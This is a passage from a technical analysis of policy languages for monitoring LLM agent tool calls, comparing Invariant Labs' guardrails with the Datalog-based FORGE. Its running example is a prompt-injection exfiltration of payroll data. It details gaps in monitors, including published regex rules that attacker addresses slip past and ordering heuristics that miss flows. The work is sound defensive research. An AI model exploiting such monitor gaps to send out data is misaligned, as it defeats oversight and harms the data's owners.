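| `(v: ToolCall) -> (vtext: ToolOutput)` | `Event(v, "call", _), Event(vt, "output", _), Before(v, vt)` |
| `vtext -> (mail: ToolCall)` | `Event(m, "call", _), Before(vt, m)` |
| `pdata -> mail` | `Before(pd, m)` |
| `vtext.tool_call_id == v.id` | `Output(vt, v)` |
| `v is tool:read_file({ path: ... })` | `Call(v, "read_file"), Arg(v, "path", f), match("vendor/.*", f)` |
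| `outside_email(mail)` | `OutsideEmail(m)` |

The remaining lines follow the same patterns. Since an output always comes after its own call, some of the conditions are redundant, and the whole rule shrinks to this:

```
OutsideEmail(c) :- Call(c, "send_email"), Arg(c, "to", a),
                   not match(".*@company\.example", a).

Violation(m) :-
    Output(vt, v), Call(v, "read_file"),
    Arg(v, "path", f), match("vendor/.*", f),
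    Output(pd, p), Call(p, "read_file"),
    Arg(p, "path", g), match("hr/payroll.*", g),
    Before(vt, m), Before(pd, m), OutsideEmail(m).
```

The trace has four calls and three outputs, so the five variables allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 576 assignments. Only one satisfies all the conditions, with `v` as event 2, `vtext` as event 3, `p` as event 4, `pdata` as event 5 and `mail` as event 8. The Datalog version returns only the email, but a rule in Invariant Labs' language can attach other matched events to its error with `raise PolicyViolation("...", source=vtext, mail=mail)`. The Datalog rule would need more variables in its head to return those events.

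A program runs the rule inline by passing the analyzer both the trace and the proposed call. In the 2024 release, the sample program added the model's reply to the trace first and then checked the whole trace. Version 0.2.0 takes past and pending events separately, and its sample program adds the reply only if the check succeeds. Refused calls therefore never enter the trace, and anyone who wants later rules to take refusals into account has to store them separately.

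### What the arrow computes

Balunović and colleagues define `a -> b` as true when a is at index i, b is at index j, and i < j, which they explain as the agent having seen a before it reached b. Invariant Labs calls `->` a data flow operator, but this definition only checks the order of the two events, not whether information passed from one to the other.

Later descriptions vary in wording. The 2024 README says that data from one call "can flow into" the other, but it also calls the two calls consecutive, although its example has an output between them. The July 2024 blog post says that data flow rules state that one variable occurs after another. *Dataflow Rules*, in Invariant Labs' undated Guardrails documentation, describes the operator as one event "followed by" another, with any number of steps in between. None of these gives a test for whether the later event used anything from the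 earlier one. Under the published definition, `->` is therefore the `Before` relation, and the payroll rule is the position-based `Alarm` rule from the previous section with its labels written out.

For one agent that keeps its whole conversation in view, the order of events is a reasonable proxy for influence. Everything earlier in the trace has reached the model, so the rule won't miss a flow that the trace contains. FORGE's edges are based on the same assumption, so both systems would block the previous section's example of a harmless afternoon email about a brochure.

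Ordering errors are more common when a rule compares two calls. Suppose a model requests `get_inbox` and `send_email` in the same message. The model wrote the email before it saw the inbox, so the inbox text can't have influenced it. But if the analyzer numbers the calls in the order listed, a rule that starts with `(a: ToolCall) -> (b: ToolCall)` will match them. A rule that starts from the output avoids this false alarm, because the output arrives after both calls. Several of Invariant Labs' own examples start from the call.

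With more than one agent, the result depends on how the traces reach the analyzer. If someone merges the two-agent run from the previous section into a single list, the payroll rule fires even though the mailing agent never received payroll data. If each agent's conversation goes through the proxy separately, the rule can miss a real violation. The payroll agent could summarise the file in a message to the mailing agent, whose own history would then contain the summary but no `read_file` call on a payroll path for the rule to match.

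The related operator `~>` requires the second event to follow the first directly. The documentation uses it to pair a call with its output, but this can fail when one message contains two calls. If the trace lists call, call, output, output, the only pair `~>` matches is the second call with the first call's output. The payroll rule avoids this error by comparing `tool_call_id` with `id`.

### Which parts of Datalog are present

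| Part of Datalog | Counterpart in Invariant Labs' language |
|---|---|
| Joins | Several variables in a rule, with comparisons between their fields |
| Several rules for one relation | `or` inside a named predicate |
| Derived relations | Named predicates, which can combine other predicates |
| Negation of a test | `not`, as in `not empty(...)` |
| Negation of an event's existence | No documented example with `not` |
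| Recursion | No documented example |

A rule can use named predicates but not the results of other rules. In Datalog, a rule adds a fact that other rules can use, whereas `raise` adds an error to a list. The documentation doesn't describe a way for one rule to check whether another has fired.

The approval step shows why the two kinds of negation differ. The rule should now fire only if nobody has approved the email. A first attempt might add these lines:

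```
    (ok: ToolOutput) -> mail
    not is_approval(ok)
```

This means that some earlier output is not an approval. The vendor document is such an output, so the rule fires whether or not anyone approved the email. This is the same mistake as the unsafe `not ApprovedBy(a, p)` in Datalog, except that here the variable has a type and a value, so the rule looks normal and runs without an error. The `not` has to apply to the whole search for an approval. The language's `count` construct accepts a maximum as well as a minimum, and a maximum of zero might work, but the reference gives no such example.

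The formal definition also lacks recursion. Every rule has a fixed number of variables, so it can describe a chain of two or three linked events but not a chain of unknown length. This limit matters less for `->` because order is transitive. If event 3 comes before 5 and 5 before 8, then 3 comes before 8, which a single comparison can check. A recursive `Tainted` relation becomes necessary only when the trace has edges that connect some events but not others.

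Balunović and colleagues allow a predicate to be any Python function, which gets around most of these limits. Such a function could search for a missing approval or follow dependencies through a graph. It could also loop forever, which Datalog rules over a finite database cannot do, and a tool that compares or simplifies rules could not analyze it.

### Testing FORGE's comparison

Palumbo and colleagues (2026) compare FORGE with six other systems, including Guardrails, in a table. They say Guardrails has an expressive policy language and deterministic enforcement but lacks recursive queries, causal dependencies and multi-agent support. They developed FORGE, a competing system, and based the table on descriptions of the products. They did not run Guardrails in their main experiments, although they cite the same Invariant Labs source for the toxic-flow policy they tested, which blocks emails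 influenced by both untrusted and sensitive data.

The documentation supports their claim about recursion. Their definition requires transitive closure over dependencies, which no documented rule can compute without a Python function.

The entry for causal dependencies is too harsh. Palumbo and colleagues define the column as policies that "reason about information flow and causal history". Guardrails has one real causal link, between an output and the call that produced it, and otherwise relies on the order of events. In a run with one agent and one growing conversation, checking order will usually produce the same verdicts as following FORGE's edges on a rule like the payroll one. The criticism is stronger for concurrent events, where order implies causal links that do not exist.

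Multi-agent support is the least disputable of the three, because Balunović and colleagues said in 2024 that their analyzer assumes a sequential list of actions. They argued that the same rules could work for branching systems if something tracked the flow between agents, but left this to future work. The later trace format still has no field for the agent that produced an event. A developer could put agents' names in the `role` field, which accepts values other than the usual ones, but the arrow would still compare positions.

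The table arguably overstates deterministic enforcement. Its definition requires guarantees that adversarial inputs cannot bypass. A rule that matches tool names and argument values can meet that requirement if it is written correctly, but a rule that relies on an injection detector cannot.

### Errors in published rules

Balunović and colleagues say that when the analyzer accepts an action, it formally guarantees that the action violates none of the rules. The guarantee covers the rules as written, and several of the published rules behave differently from their descriptions.

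The Guardrails launch post includes a rule against emailing outsiders after reading the inbox, and the page for version 0.3.5 repeats it. The rule's pattern for an outside address is `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. In a regular expression, square brackets that open with `^` match one character that is not in the list, so the pattern checks only that the first character after the `@` does not occur in "ourcompany.com". It catches `bob@bank.example` but misses any address whose domain begins with a, c, m, n, o, p, r, u or y, including the attacker's address in the payroll example, `audit@outside.example`.

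A pattern in the 2024 README accepts any address whose domain starts with `acme.com`, so an attacker who owned `attacker.example` could receive mail at `acme.com.attacker.example`.

Two rules in the workshop paper contain errors. One is meant to stop an agent from sending email after it reads personal data, unless the recipient owns the document. The published condition checks whether the owner and the recipient are equal, so it would flag the permitted emails and miss the others. The other rule is meant to forbid a risky kind of code after a visit to an untrusted website, but its pattern, read as an ordinary regular expression, matches addresses that begin with `trusted.com`.

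These four errors come from the language's designers, and a quick reader would miss each one, though they may be slips in examples that nobody deployed. The paper supports its claim of effectiveness with example rules and reports no measured runs of the analyzer against attacks. Testing each rule on one safe and one forbidden trace would have exposed all four errors, provided the forbidden traces for the address patterns used the right addresses.

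### Use and maintenance

The language found some use outside the company, in an Invariant-based security analyzer that OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, listed in its documentation as of September 2025. The analyzer accepts a policy and has two documented checks, both for web browsing. One tests whether a user's request is suitable for a browsing agent, and the other tests whether text the agent is about to type into a web form is harmful. Both checks use only the latest element of the trace, so neither needs the arrow.

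The software security company Snyk (2025) announced on 24 June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs and would integrate its work into the AI Trust Platform. SiliconANGLE reported the same day that the price was undisclosed.

Development of the open-source tools continued for at least a while after the sale. A late-2025 copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub page shows updates to the trace viewer Explorer on 20 October and to mcp-scan, a scanner for MCP connections, on 3 November. The scanner had 1,235 stars, while the repository that contains the rule language had 359. Invariant Labs also documents the language's `raise` rules and arrow for use with mcp-scan.

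The signs are weaker for the language itself. A third-party directory, MeshKore's *invariant* (2026), lists the repository's last activity as 12 January 2026, without specifying what changed. The newest release on the Python package index was still 0.3.5 on 7 May 2026. A team adopting the language now may have to maintain its own copy, which the open-source release allows. The rules are less of a commitment, because any that avoid detectors and Python functions can move to a Datalog engine using the translation above.

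## What joins, recursion and negation can express over a trace

Rules in Invariant Labs' language can join events and compare their order, and FORGE's rules can also use recursion. We can find out what each feature adds by looking for two traces that a rule should treat differently. If every rule in a fragment of Datalog gives the same answer on both, writing the right rule requires a feature that the fragment lacks.

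### Joins and order

A rule with neither `not` nor recursion searches for a fixed number of facts that fit together. This is enough for Bell–LaPadula, a secrecy policy based on clearance levels, which Palumbo and colleagues enforce with two rules. In the notation used here, the rule for reading files is:

```
Allow(c) :- Call(c, "read_file"), Arg(c, "path", f), FileLevel(f, m),
            By(c, x), Clearance(x, n), n >= m.
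```

The last condition compares the agent's clearance `n` with the file's level `m`. The other rule lets an agent email only recipients whose clearance is at least as high as its own. Neither rule depends on what happened earlier in the run. An agent with top-secret clearance therefore cannot email a public brochure to a colleague with lower clearance, even if it has never opened a secret file.

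Joins alone also cannot express "the agent emailed an outsider after reading payroll data". Take one run in which the agent reads the payroll file and then sends the email, and another in which it sends the email first. Apart from the event numbers, both runs have the same `Call`, `Arg`, `SensitiveInput` and `ExternalSend` facts. A rule that never compares positions will flag both emails or neither. With the `Before` relation, one rule separates them:

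```
Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), SensitiveInput(s), Before(s, a).
```

*VIGIL* describes a policy language built from the same parts: patterns that select events, constraints on their order, and shared variables.

### Requiring an approval

Suppose again that the company accepts an outside email if an approval came first. Positive rules, meaning rules without `not`, cannot identify the emails that lack one. Let D be the facts of the payroll run without an approval, and D′ the same facts plus `ApprovalGranted(7)`. A correct program derives `Violation(8)` from D but not from D′. But D′ contains every fact in D, so any sequence of positive rules that derives `Violation(8)` from D also derives it from D′.

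*Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, calls queries without negation monotonic, because adding facts can only add answers. They remain monotonic with recursion and with comparisons such as `p < q`, which stay true when the recorder adds more facts.

The recorder could write `ApprovalRefused(7)` when the reply is a no, and a positive rule could match that row. It would still miss the emails for which nobody requested approval. With negation, two non-recursive rules cover both cases:

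```
Approved(a)  :- ExternalSend(a), ApprovalGranted(y), Before(y, a).
Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not Approved(a).
```

Negating a relation that itself uses negation allows finer conditions. For example, an approval could lapse when the agent reads more payroll data:

```
Lapsed(y, a) :- ApprovalGranted(y), SensitiveInput(s), ExternalSend(a),
                Before(y, s), Before(s, a).
Valid(a)     :- ApprovalGranted(y), ExternalSend(a), Before(y, a),
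                not Lapsed(y, a).
Violation(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not Valid(a).
```

In the payroll run, the data arrives at event 5 and the approval at event 7, so the email passes. If the agent had opened another payroll file after the approval, the email would have been a violation.

Non-recursive rules with negation can express exactly what first-order logic can express with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all" over the values in the database. Dantsin and colleagues also equate the safe rules of this kind with a core part of SQL, roughly SQL without grouping and aggregates. A company that keeps its traces in a SQL database can therefore run these safe rules as SQL queries, without a Datalog engine.

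### Chains of unknown length

Without recursion, following taint takes a separate rule for each length of chain:

```
Near(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Near(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), UntrustedInput(d).
Near(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), DependsOn(d, c), UntrustedInput(c).
```

If the recorder stores only the nearest dependencies, the email in the payroll run is five links away from the vendor document, so these rules miss it. Rules for up to five links would catch it, but would miss it if the agent made one more tool call, which would add two links.

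Without recursion, joins and negation cannot express how taint spreads along chains of any length. Dantsin and colleagues cite a theorem by Ajtai and Gurevich that a Datalog query has an equivalent first-order formula only if it is bounded, meaning that some fixed number of rounds is enough on every database. Taint needs n + 1 rounds to travel along a chain of n links, so no fixed number is enough. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) sketches a proof that first-order temporal formulas similarly cannot express a reachability rule over graphs of every size.

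The same paper points out that one can list all the simple paths in a fixed, finite graph in advance, which works for some agent systems. FORGE links each model reply to everything in the model's history, so within one conversation a single link connects the email to the document. Chains get longer when agents pass messages on. If a system has four agents that never lose their histories, the shortest route from the document to the email goes through each agent at most once, so a modest set of non-recursive rules could cover every route. That set would not be enough if agents could start new agents or pass data through any number of files.

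The toxic-flow policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested handles all these cases with recursion. In the notation used here, it becomes:

```
Tainted(o) :- Output(o, c), Call(c, "read_file"),
              Arg(c, "path", f), UntrustedPath(f).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

Deny(c) :- Call(c, "send_email"), Arg(c, "to", r), OutsideAddress(r),
           Tainted(c), HasSecret(c).
```

The second rule follows as many dependencies as there are, and `HasSecret` has a recursive rule of the same form.

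Unlike the clearance rules, this policy lets the agent open any file. It contains no `not`, so it still cannot make an exception for approved emails.

### An even number of calls

Suppose a tool called `toggle_sharing` makes a private folder public, and a second call makes it private again. A rule that detects when the agent writes payroll data to a public folder must check whether the number of earlier toggles is odd or even.

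Non-recursive rules cannot determine the folder's state from its toggles, even with negation and the order of events. This follows from a theorem by Schützenberger, which Cohen, Perrin and Pin connect to first-order logic in *On the expressive power of temporal logic*. For any yes-or-no question that first-order logic can express about a sequence of labels, there is a number n such that repeating a block of events n times or n + 1 times gives the same answer. But n toggles and n + 1 toggles leave the folder in opposite states.

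Recursive rules can carry the state from one event to the next. They need to know which event comes first and which follows directly, and both can be defined from `Before`:

```
Toggle(e)     :- Call(e, "toggle_sharing").
Other(e)      :- Event(e, _, _), not Toggle(e).

HasEarlier(e) :- Before(_, e).
First(e)      :- Event(e, _, _), not HasEarlier(e).
Gap(d, e)     :- Before(d, x), Before(x, e).
Next(d, e)    :- Before(d, e), not Gap(d, e).

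Odd(e)  :- First(e), Toggle(e).
Even(e) :- First(e), Other(e).
Odd(e)  :- Next(d, e), Even(d), Toggle(e).
Even(e) :- Next(d, e), Odd(d),  Toggle(e).
Odd(e)  :- Next(d, e), Odd(d),  Other(e).
Even(e) :- Next(d, e), Even(d), Other(e).
```

Here is a short run, leaving out tool outputs and assuming that every toggle succeeds:

| Position | Event | Derived fact | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | `Even(1)` | Private |
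| 2 | `toggle_sharing` | `Odd(2)` | Public |
| 3 | `write_file` with payroll data | `Odd(3)` | Public |
| 4 | `toggle_sharing` | `Even(4)` | Private |
| 5 | `write_file` with payroll data | `Even(5)` | Private |

A violation rule for payroll writes with `Odd` returns only event 3. Each event needs its own position in the order. If two toggles shared a position, as parallel calls can, both would become `Odd` and the rules would miscount.

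Non-recursive rules also can't follow dependency chains of arbitrary length, even with access to positions. A non-recursive rule can link each toggle to the one two toggles before it. Following these links back from the last toggle leads to the first one exactly when the total is odd. If non-recursive rules could follow chains of arbitrary length, they could therefore test for parity, which they can't do even with access to positions.

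For someone who controls the tool, it is easier to include the folder's new setting in each output. A rule would then need only the latest output and no recursion.

### Recursion and negation together

Some requirements need a chain of unknown length inside a "for all". The scan requirement in FORGE's coding-agent policy is an example. A violation is a push that depends on an edit that no passing scan covers:

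```
Reaches(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, d).
Reaches(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, x), Reaches(x, d).

Covered(a, e) :- Push(a), Reaches(a, s), PassedScan(s),
                 Reaches(s, e), Edit(e).
Violation(a)  :- Push(a), Edit(e), Reaches(a, e), not Covered(a, e).
```

The program can be stratified, with `Violation` on level 2 and the other derived relations on level 1. Without recursion, the rules could check only short chains, and without negation, they could find a covered edit but not show that every edit was covered.

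These rules, like those for taint and parity, are linear, meaning each rule body contains at most one relation from its own stratum. According to *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace* (2018), linear stratified Datalog is equivalent to transitive closure logic, which is first-order logic plus an operator for following chains. This smaller language can express much of what people want from a trace checker.

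The full language still cannot determine whether the number of agents in a run is even if the database stores them as an unordered set. The parity rules worked by stepping from one event to the next, and an unordered set has no next member. Dantsin and colleagues base the formal proof on a 0–1 law, which says that any fixed query in these versions of Datalog becomes almost surely true or almost surely false as databases grow. Parity does neither, because the answer alternates as agents are added.

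### Traces reduced to labels

Many monitors keep only a label for each event, such as r for a payroll read, a for an approval and s for an outside email. A run then becomes a word like "ras", and a policy becomes a set of forbidden words. Here are three ways to describe the runs in which an outside email precedes every approval:

| Notation | Forbidden runs |
|---|---|
| First-order logic | ∃x (s(x) ∧ ¬∃y (y < x ∧ a(y))) |
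| Linear temporal logic | (¬a) U s |
| Star-free expression | (∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ)ᶜ s ∅ᶜ |

In the temporal formula, U means "until", so the formula holds when an outside email occurs and no approval comes before it. In the star-free expression, the raised c means "every sequence except these", so ∅ᶜ matches any sequence of events. The whole expression therefore matches a stretch without an approval, then an outside email, then anything. Star-free expressions can combine letters by concatenation, union and complement, but they can't use the star, which means "any number of repetitions".

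Kamp proved that linear temporal logic and first-order logic define the same sets of words. Tesson and Thérien, in *Logic Meets Algebra*, credit McNaughton and Papert with the proof that these sets are exactly the star-free languages. Non-recursive Datalog with order and negation therefore has the same expressive power, as long as its rules use only labels.

Star-free languages can still contain repetition. One of Tesson and Thérien's examples is "abab…ab", which can be described without a star as the words that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. Non-recursive rules can therefore check that a run alternates between locking and unlocking a file, but they can't track the lock's state if a single action toggles it.

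Several agent monitors use this level of description. *SoK* (2026) surveys TemporalGuard, which turns messages into true-or-false propositions and checks them against temporal formulas about the past. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles temporal contracts into finite automata. A contract's atomic conditions can compare a call count with a limit, but the session state stores the count and the formula uses only the true-or-false result.

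**Monadic Datalog.** In monadic Datalog, every derived predicate has one argument, as `Odd` and `Even` do. Gottlob and Koch proved in *Monadic Datalog and the Expressive Power of Languages for Web Information Extraction* that, on labelled trees, monadic Datalog can select exactly the sets of nodes that monadic second-order logic can define. This logic extends first-order logic with variables for sets of positions. It can express that the number of toggles is even by stating that some set contains the first toggle and every second toggle after it, but not the last toggle.

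A linear trace is a tree in which no node has more than one child. By Büchi's theorem, monadic second-order logic and finite automata can define the same patterns on such traces, so monadic Datalog can detect any pattern that a finite automaton can. Monadic Datalog rules can define only one-argument relations, so the database must already contain the two-argument relations for neighbouring events, such as `Next`.

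Gottlob and Koch's parity program counts labelled nodes from the leaves of a tree upwards. A similar program could give a separate answer for each branch of a run in which agents delegate tasks to sub-agents. On general event graphs, where branches can merge again, one can still translate monadic Datalog into the logic, but the theorem no longer gives a translation back.

Derived predicates with two arguments go further. Suppose transactions may nest, and each must close before the one around it. A finite automaton cannot remember an unlimited number of open transactions, but these rules pair each beginning with its end, on a trace cut down to those two labels:

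```
Match(b, c) :- Begin(b), Next(b, c), End(c).
Match(b, c) :- Begin(b), Next(b, x), Block(x, y), Next(y, c), End(c).
Block(x, y) :- Match(x, y).
Block(x, z) :- Match(x, y), Next(y, w), Block(w, z).
```

**Limits of labels.** *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should pick the cheapest concert ticket on offer. Labels such as "offer" and "bookmark" omit the prices, so no formula over them can check whether the agent picked the cheapest ticket. One can add a label for every known value, and Gottlob and Koch note that their results still hold with infinitely many labels, but each query can mention only finitely many. A rule that refers to the same file at different steps, whichever file it is, needs a join on the recorded path.

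### Every polynomial-time query, given an order

On an ordered database, stratified Datalog can express exactly the queries that some program can answer in polynomial time, which means at most about nᵏ steps on a database with n values, for some fixed k. A database is ordered if it includes relations for the first value, the last value, and which value comes directly after which. Dantsin and colleagues attribute the result to Papadimitriou and Grädel and say it is implicit in work by Vardi, Immerman and Leivant.

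One half of the theorem is that a fixed set of stratified rules always finishes in polynomial time. The other half takes any polynomial-time program and imitates it with rules. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. If the machine needs fewer than nᵏ steps, a list of k values can number each step, much as digits do. With ten values, lists of three give 1,000 numbers. The order on single values yields an order on the lists.
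2. The database becomes the initial tape. For a relation `G`, the cell for the pair (x, y) holds 1 if `G(x, y)` is in the database and 0 if it isn't.
3. Further rules derive the machine's state and the tape's contents at each step from those at the step before.
4. A last rule derives `accept` if the machine reaches an accepting state.

Negation appears only in step 2, to write the zeros. Short statements of the theorem, such as the one that opens *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019), omit this negation, but without it every query would be monotonic and the approval rule could not be expressed. The paper also shows that letting relations take other relations as arguments extends Datalog to exponential-time queries and beyond.

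The theorem means that stratified rules can decide any question that an ordinary program can decide from the recorded facts in polynomial time. The rules may be long and hard to read, as rules that simulate a Turing machine are.

### Whether a trace supplies the order

The theorem requires an order on every value in the database, including file paths and addresses. In a linear trace, positions order the events, and the other values can take their order from where they first occur:

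```
EarlierUse(v, e) :- Arg(d, _, v), Before(d, e).
FirstUse(v, e)   :- Arg(e, _, v), not EarlierUse(v, e).
Precedes(v, w)   :- FirstUse(v, d), FirstUse(w, e), Before(d, e).
```

For the arguments in the payroll run, this gives the vendor path, the payroll path, the approval question and the outside address, in that order. If two values first appear in the same call, the argument name or list position can decide their order.

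This construction does not order values that appear only in domain facts. For example, the address `dana@company.example` is in `InternalAddress` but in none of the run's arguments, so it has no first occurrence. Such values need an order from another source, such as row numbers in the staff directory. An engine that can compare any two strings alphabetically already provides an order for all text values. With these additions, a linear trace is an ordered database and the theorem applies.

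An event graph on its own leaves concurrent events unordered, which can limit what rules can compute. Suppose one agent sends the same request to a group of identical helpers, and each returns the same reply. Swapping two helpers leaves the graph unchanged, so no rule over the graph can process them one at a time or determine whether their number is even.

The recorder can fix this by numbering events as they arrive. Any numbering gives the same answer to the question about helpers, but other rules depend on which numbering is used. If one agent toggles sharing while another writes to the folder, and the graph does not order the two events, arrival numbers will produce a definite answer that the recorded dependencies do not support. Treating arrival order as evidence that one event influenced another would also bring back the false alarm about the mailing agent that never received the payroll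 data.

### Questions the facts cannot answer

The theorem covers questions about the recorded facts. FORGE computes each verdict from the facts of one run, so any two situations with the same facts get the same verdict, however powerful the rules are.

A privacy policy might require that an agent's public replies stay the same whatever the payroll file contains. This policy concerns many possible runs, and a single run can't show whether an agent complies, because an agent that leaks and one that doesn't may give the same reply. If the database stores several runs with run identifiers, rules can compare them and may find two whose replies differ, but they can't check runs that weren't recorded.

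Finding out whether the agent would have sent the email without the injected instruction also requires another run, with the instruction removed. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so one repetition would be weak evidence.

Rules also cannot establish that a text influenced a call. The trace can contain the same may-depend edges whether the model copied a salary from the payroll file into the email or ignored the file. `Tainted(8)` is exact with respect to the recorded edges, but those edges are only an estimate of influence.

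Datalog can compare the text in a trace with other values, but it can't interpret what the text means. For example, FORGE's policy for an airline's customer-service agent blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer asked for luggage. A parser outside the Datalog rules has to determine that from what the customer wrote. If the parser misses an unusually worded request, the rule blocks a legitimate booking.

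### Outside functions and termination

Palumbo and colleagues say that evaluation terminates on every finite database and yields a unique result. This is true of Datalog with stratified negation, but FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, and the guarantee then depends on those functions.

Like the Python functions in Invariant Labs' rules, an outside function may never return, perhaps because it is waiting for a remote service. Functions that create new values cause a less obvious problem. Dantsin and colleagues give a two-line program, `p(a)` and `p(f(x)) :- p(x)`, which derives `p(a)`, `p(f(a))`, `p(f(f(a)))` and so on forever. A trace policy could do the same by accident:

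```
Derived(t)          :- UntrustedText(t).
Derived(summary(t)) :- Derived(t).
```

If `summary` returns a new text each time, evaluation never reaches a fixpoint. Adding 1 to a number in a recursive rule has the same effect unless another condition stops it.

FORGE's published toxic-flow rules use functions only to read and test arguments, and they never put a function's result in the head of a recursive rule, so evaluation finishes if every function call does. For the result to be unique, each function must also return the same output whenever the engine repeats a call, which a language model may fail to do.

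Running the outside functions before evaluation and storing their answers as facts restores both properties for the Datalog part. The functions still need a time limit, and a function that exceeds it should leave a row with the value "unknown" so that the policy can block the call.

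## Checking for missing steps while the run is unfinished

An inline check evaluates its rules repeatedly as the record grows. If a rule contains `not`, a later event can invalidate an earlier result. For example, a company might have two rules that look alike: an outside email needs earlier approval, and every payroll read must be logged.

```
Approved(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), ApprovalGranted(y), Before(y, a).
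Unapproved(a)  :- ExternalSend(a), not Approved(a).

LogEntry(s, l) :- SensitiveInput(s), Output(s, c), Arg(c, "path", f),
                  Call(l, "log_access"), Arg(l, "path", f), Before(s, l).
Logged(s)      :- LogEntry(s, _).
Unlogged(s)    :- SensitiveInput(s), not Logged(s).
```

Suppose the reply at event 7 is no, the agent proposes the email anyway at event 8, and it calls `log_access` at event 9 to record that it read the payroll file.

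| Latest event | Answers to `Unapproved` | Answers to `Unlogged` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | none | none |
| 5 to 7 | none | event 5 |
| 8 | event 8 | event 5 |
| 9 | event 8 | none |

`Unapproved(8)` appears when the agent proposes the email, and it stays. An approval at event 12 would not remove it, because the approval must come before event 8. `Unlogged(5)` appears as soon as the payroll data arrives and disappears four events later. A checker that treated `Unlogged(5)` as a violation would refuse the approval request at event 6, although the agent still had time to write the log entry.

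### When a reported violation is final

A verdict is stable if no continuation of the run can change it. If the query is monotone, every violation it reports is stable, because a continuation only adds facts. The toxic-flow rule without the approval condition is monotone.

With negation, a violation is still stable if the negated conditions concern only events before the one being judged and the record of those events is complete. For example, once `Unapproved(8)` appears, only a new fact `ApprovalGranted(y)` with y before 8 could remove it. No such fact can appear, because every new event comes after 8 and the record already holds all the facts about earlier events. The same holds for recursive relations such as `HasApproval`, since dependency edges lead only to earlier events.

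If the positive conditions also concern only the past, later events cannot change a finding of no violation at event 8 either. Inline checks depend on this because nobody can recall an email after the checker has released it.

Both arguments can be invalid if domain facts change during the run. `ExternalSend` contains `not InternalAddress(a)`, so if someone adds `audit@outside.example` to the staff directory during the run, the violation at event 8 disappears. Using one fixed copy of the directory for the whole run prevents this.

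### Moving a negation into the past

A rule's author can often rewrite an unstable rule as follows:

1. Trace each negated relation back to the base facts that could make it true.
2. Ask whether those facts could concern events after the one in the rule's head.
3. If only earlier events should count, add a `Before` condition. Without one, an approval given after an email would excuse it.
4. If later events should count, choose a later event by which the step must have happened, and make the rule judge that event instead.
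5. Make sure that the record is complete up to the event being judged.

For the payroll log, the fourth step could require an entry before the next outside email or the end of the run, whichever comes first:

```
Gate(g)         :- ExternalSend(g).
Gate(g)         :- RunEnd(g).
LoggedBy(s, g)  :- LogEntry(s, l), Before(l, g).
GateBreach(g)   :- Gate(g), SensitiveInput(s), Before(s, g),
                   not LoggedBy(s, g).
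```

`GateBreach(8)` now holds, and the log entry at event 9 does not remove it. If the agent proposes the email again at event 11, the log condition is met and only the approval is missing. The retry is a new event with more events before it, so it can get a different verdict without changing the one for event 8.

Palumbo and colleagues use this method in FORGE's coding-agent policy, which checks for missing scans when the agent tries to push its code. In their example, the agent writes a database query that is vulnerable to SQL injection, but the code passes its unit tests. FORGE blocks the push because no scan covers the edit. The agent then runs the scanner, which finds the flaw, and FORGE allows the push after a repair and a clean scan. A second rule blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are unscanned, so that scans find problems earlier.

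Another FORGE policy withholds details of an unreleased product from a client until a vice-president approves, so the details stay withheld if the vice-president never answers. The rule counts an approval only if dependency edges lead from it to the current reply.

### True, false and not yet known

Runtime verification is the study of programs that check a running system against a formal requirement. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two verdicts are too few for an unfinished run. For a requirement φ and a finite sequence of events u, they define three:

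- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

The paper's main example is a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. In linear temporal logic, the requirement is (¬spawn) U init. The monitor returns "?" until one of the two events occurs. The verdict then becomes false if a thread started first or true if initialisation finished first, whatever happens afterwards.

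When an approval replaces initialisation and an outside email replaces the thread, the same monitor returns "?" at events 1 to 7 of the payroll run and "false" at event 8. If one approval covers all later emails, a yes at event 7 would have made the verdict "true". The Datalog query returns an empty answer for both "?" and "true", so an empty answer doesn't show whether the requirement is already met.

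To compute the verdict, Bauer and colleagues run two automata, one for φ and one for its negation. The verdict is false if no continuation of the run can satisfy φ, and true if none can satisfy the negation. The monitor therefore reports a result at the first event that settles it. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their implementation avoids one of the two exponentials by computing some of the states only when the run reaches them.

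The logging requirement is G(r → F l), where r is a payroll read, l is a log entry, G means "always" and F means "eventually". Any finite run can still end up satisfying or violating it, because the agent could write the missing entry and never read payroll data again, or read the file once more and never log it. The monitor therefore returns "?" after every event, which makes it useless. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation of it can produce a true or false verdict. For this requirement, even the empty run is an ugly prefix. `Unlogged(5)` therefore describes an open obligation, so `OpenObligation` would be a better name for the relation.

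The approval rule is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. A requirement is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that guarantees success. Bauer and colleagues show that a monitor can also be useful for some requirements of neither kind. In an example adapted from theirs, every action must be sandboxed or supervised until someone signs off, or else every action must be sandboxed forever. A sign-off settles the requirement as true, and an action that is neither sandboxed nor supervised settles it as false. If neither happens, the monitor returns "?" forever, even though an endless run that is always sandboxed satisfies the requirement and one that is supervised but not sandboxed breaks it.

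### Deadlines and the end of a run

Because agent runs end, an explicit end event turns the logging requirement into a safety property: the run must not end while a payroll read is unlogged. The program around the agent should write that event, and must do so even after a crash or timeout, because an auditor would want to find a run that crashed between the read and the log entry.

Long-running agents need a deadline as well. The following rules allow three positions after the payroll data arrives:

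```
InTime(s)  :- LogEntry(s, l), Event(s, _, p), Event(l, _, q),
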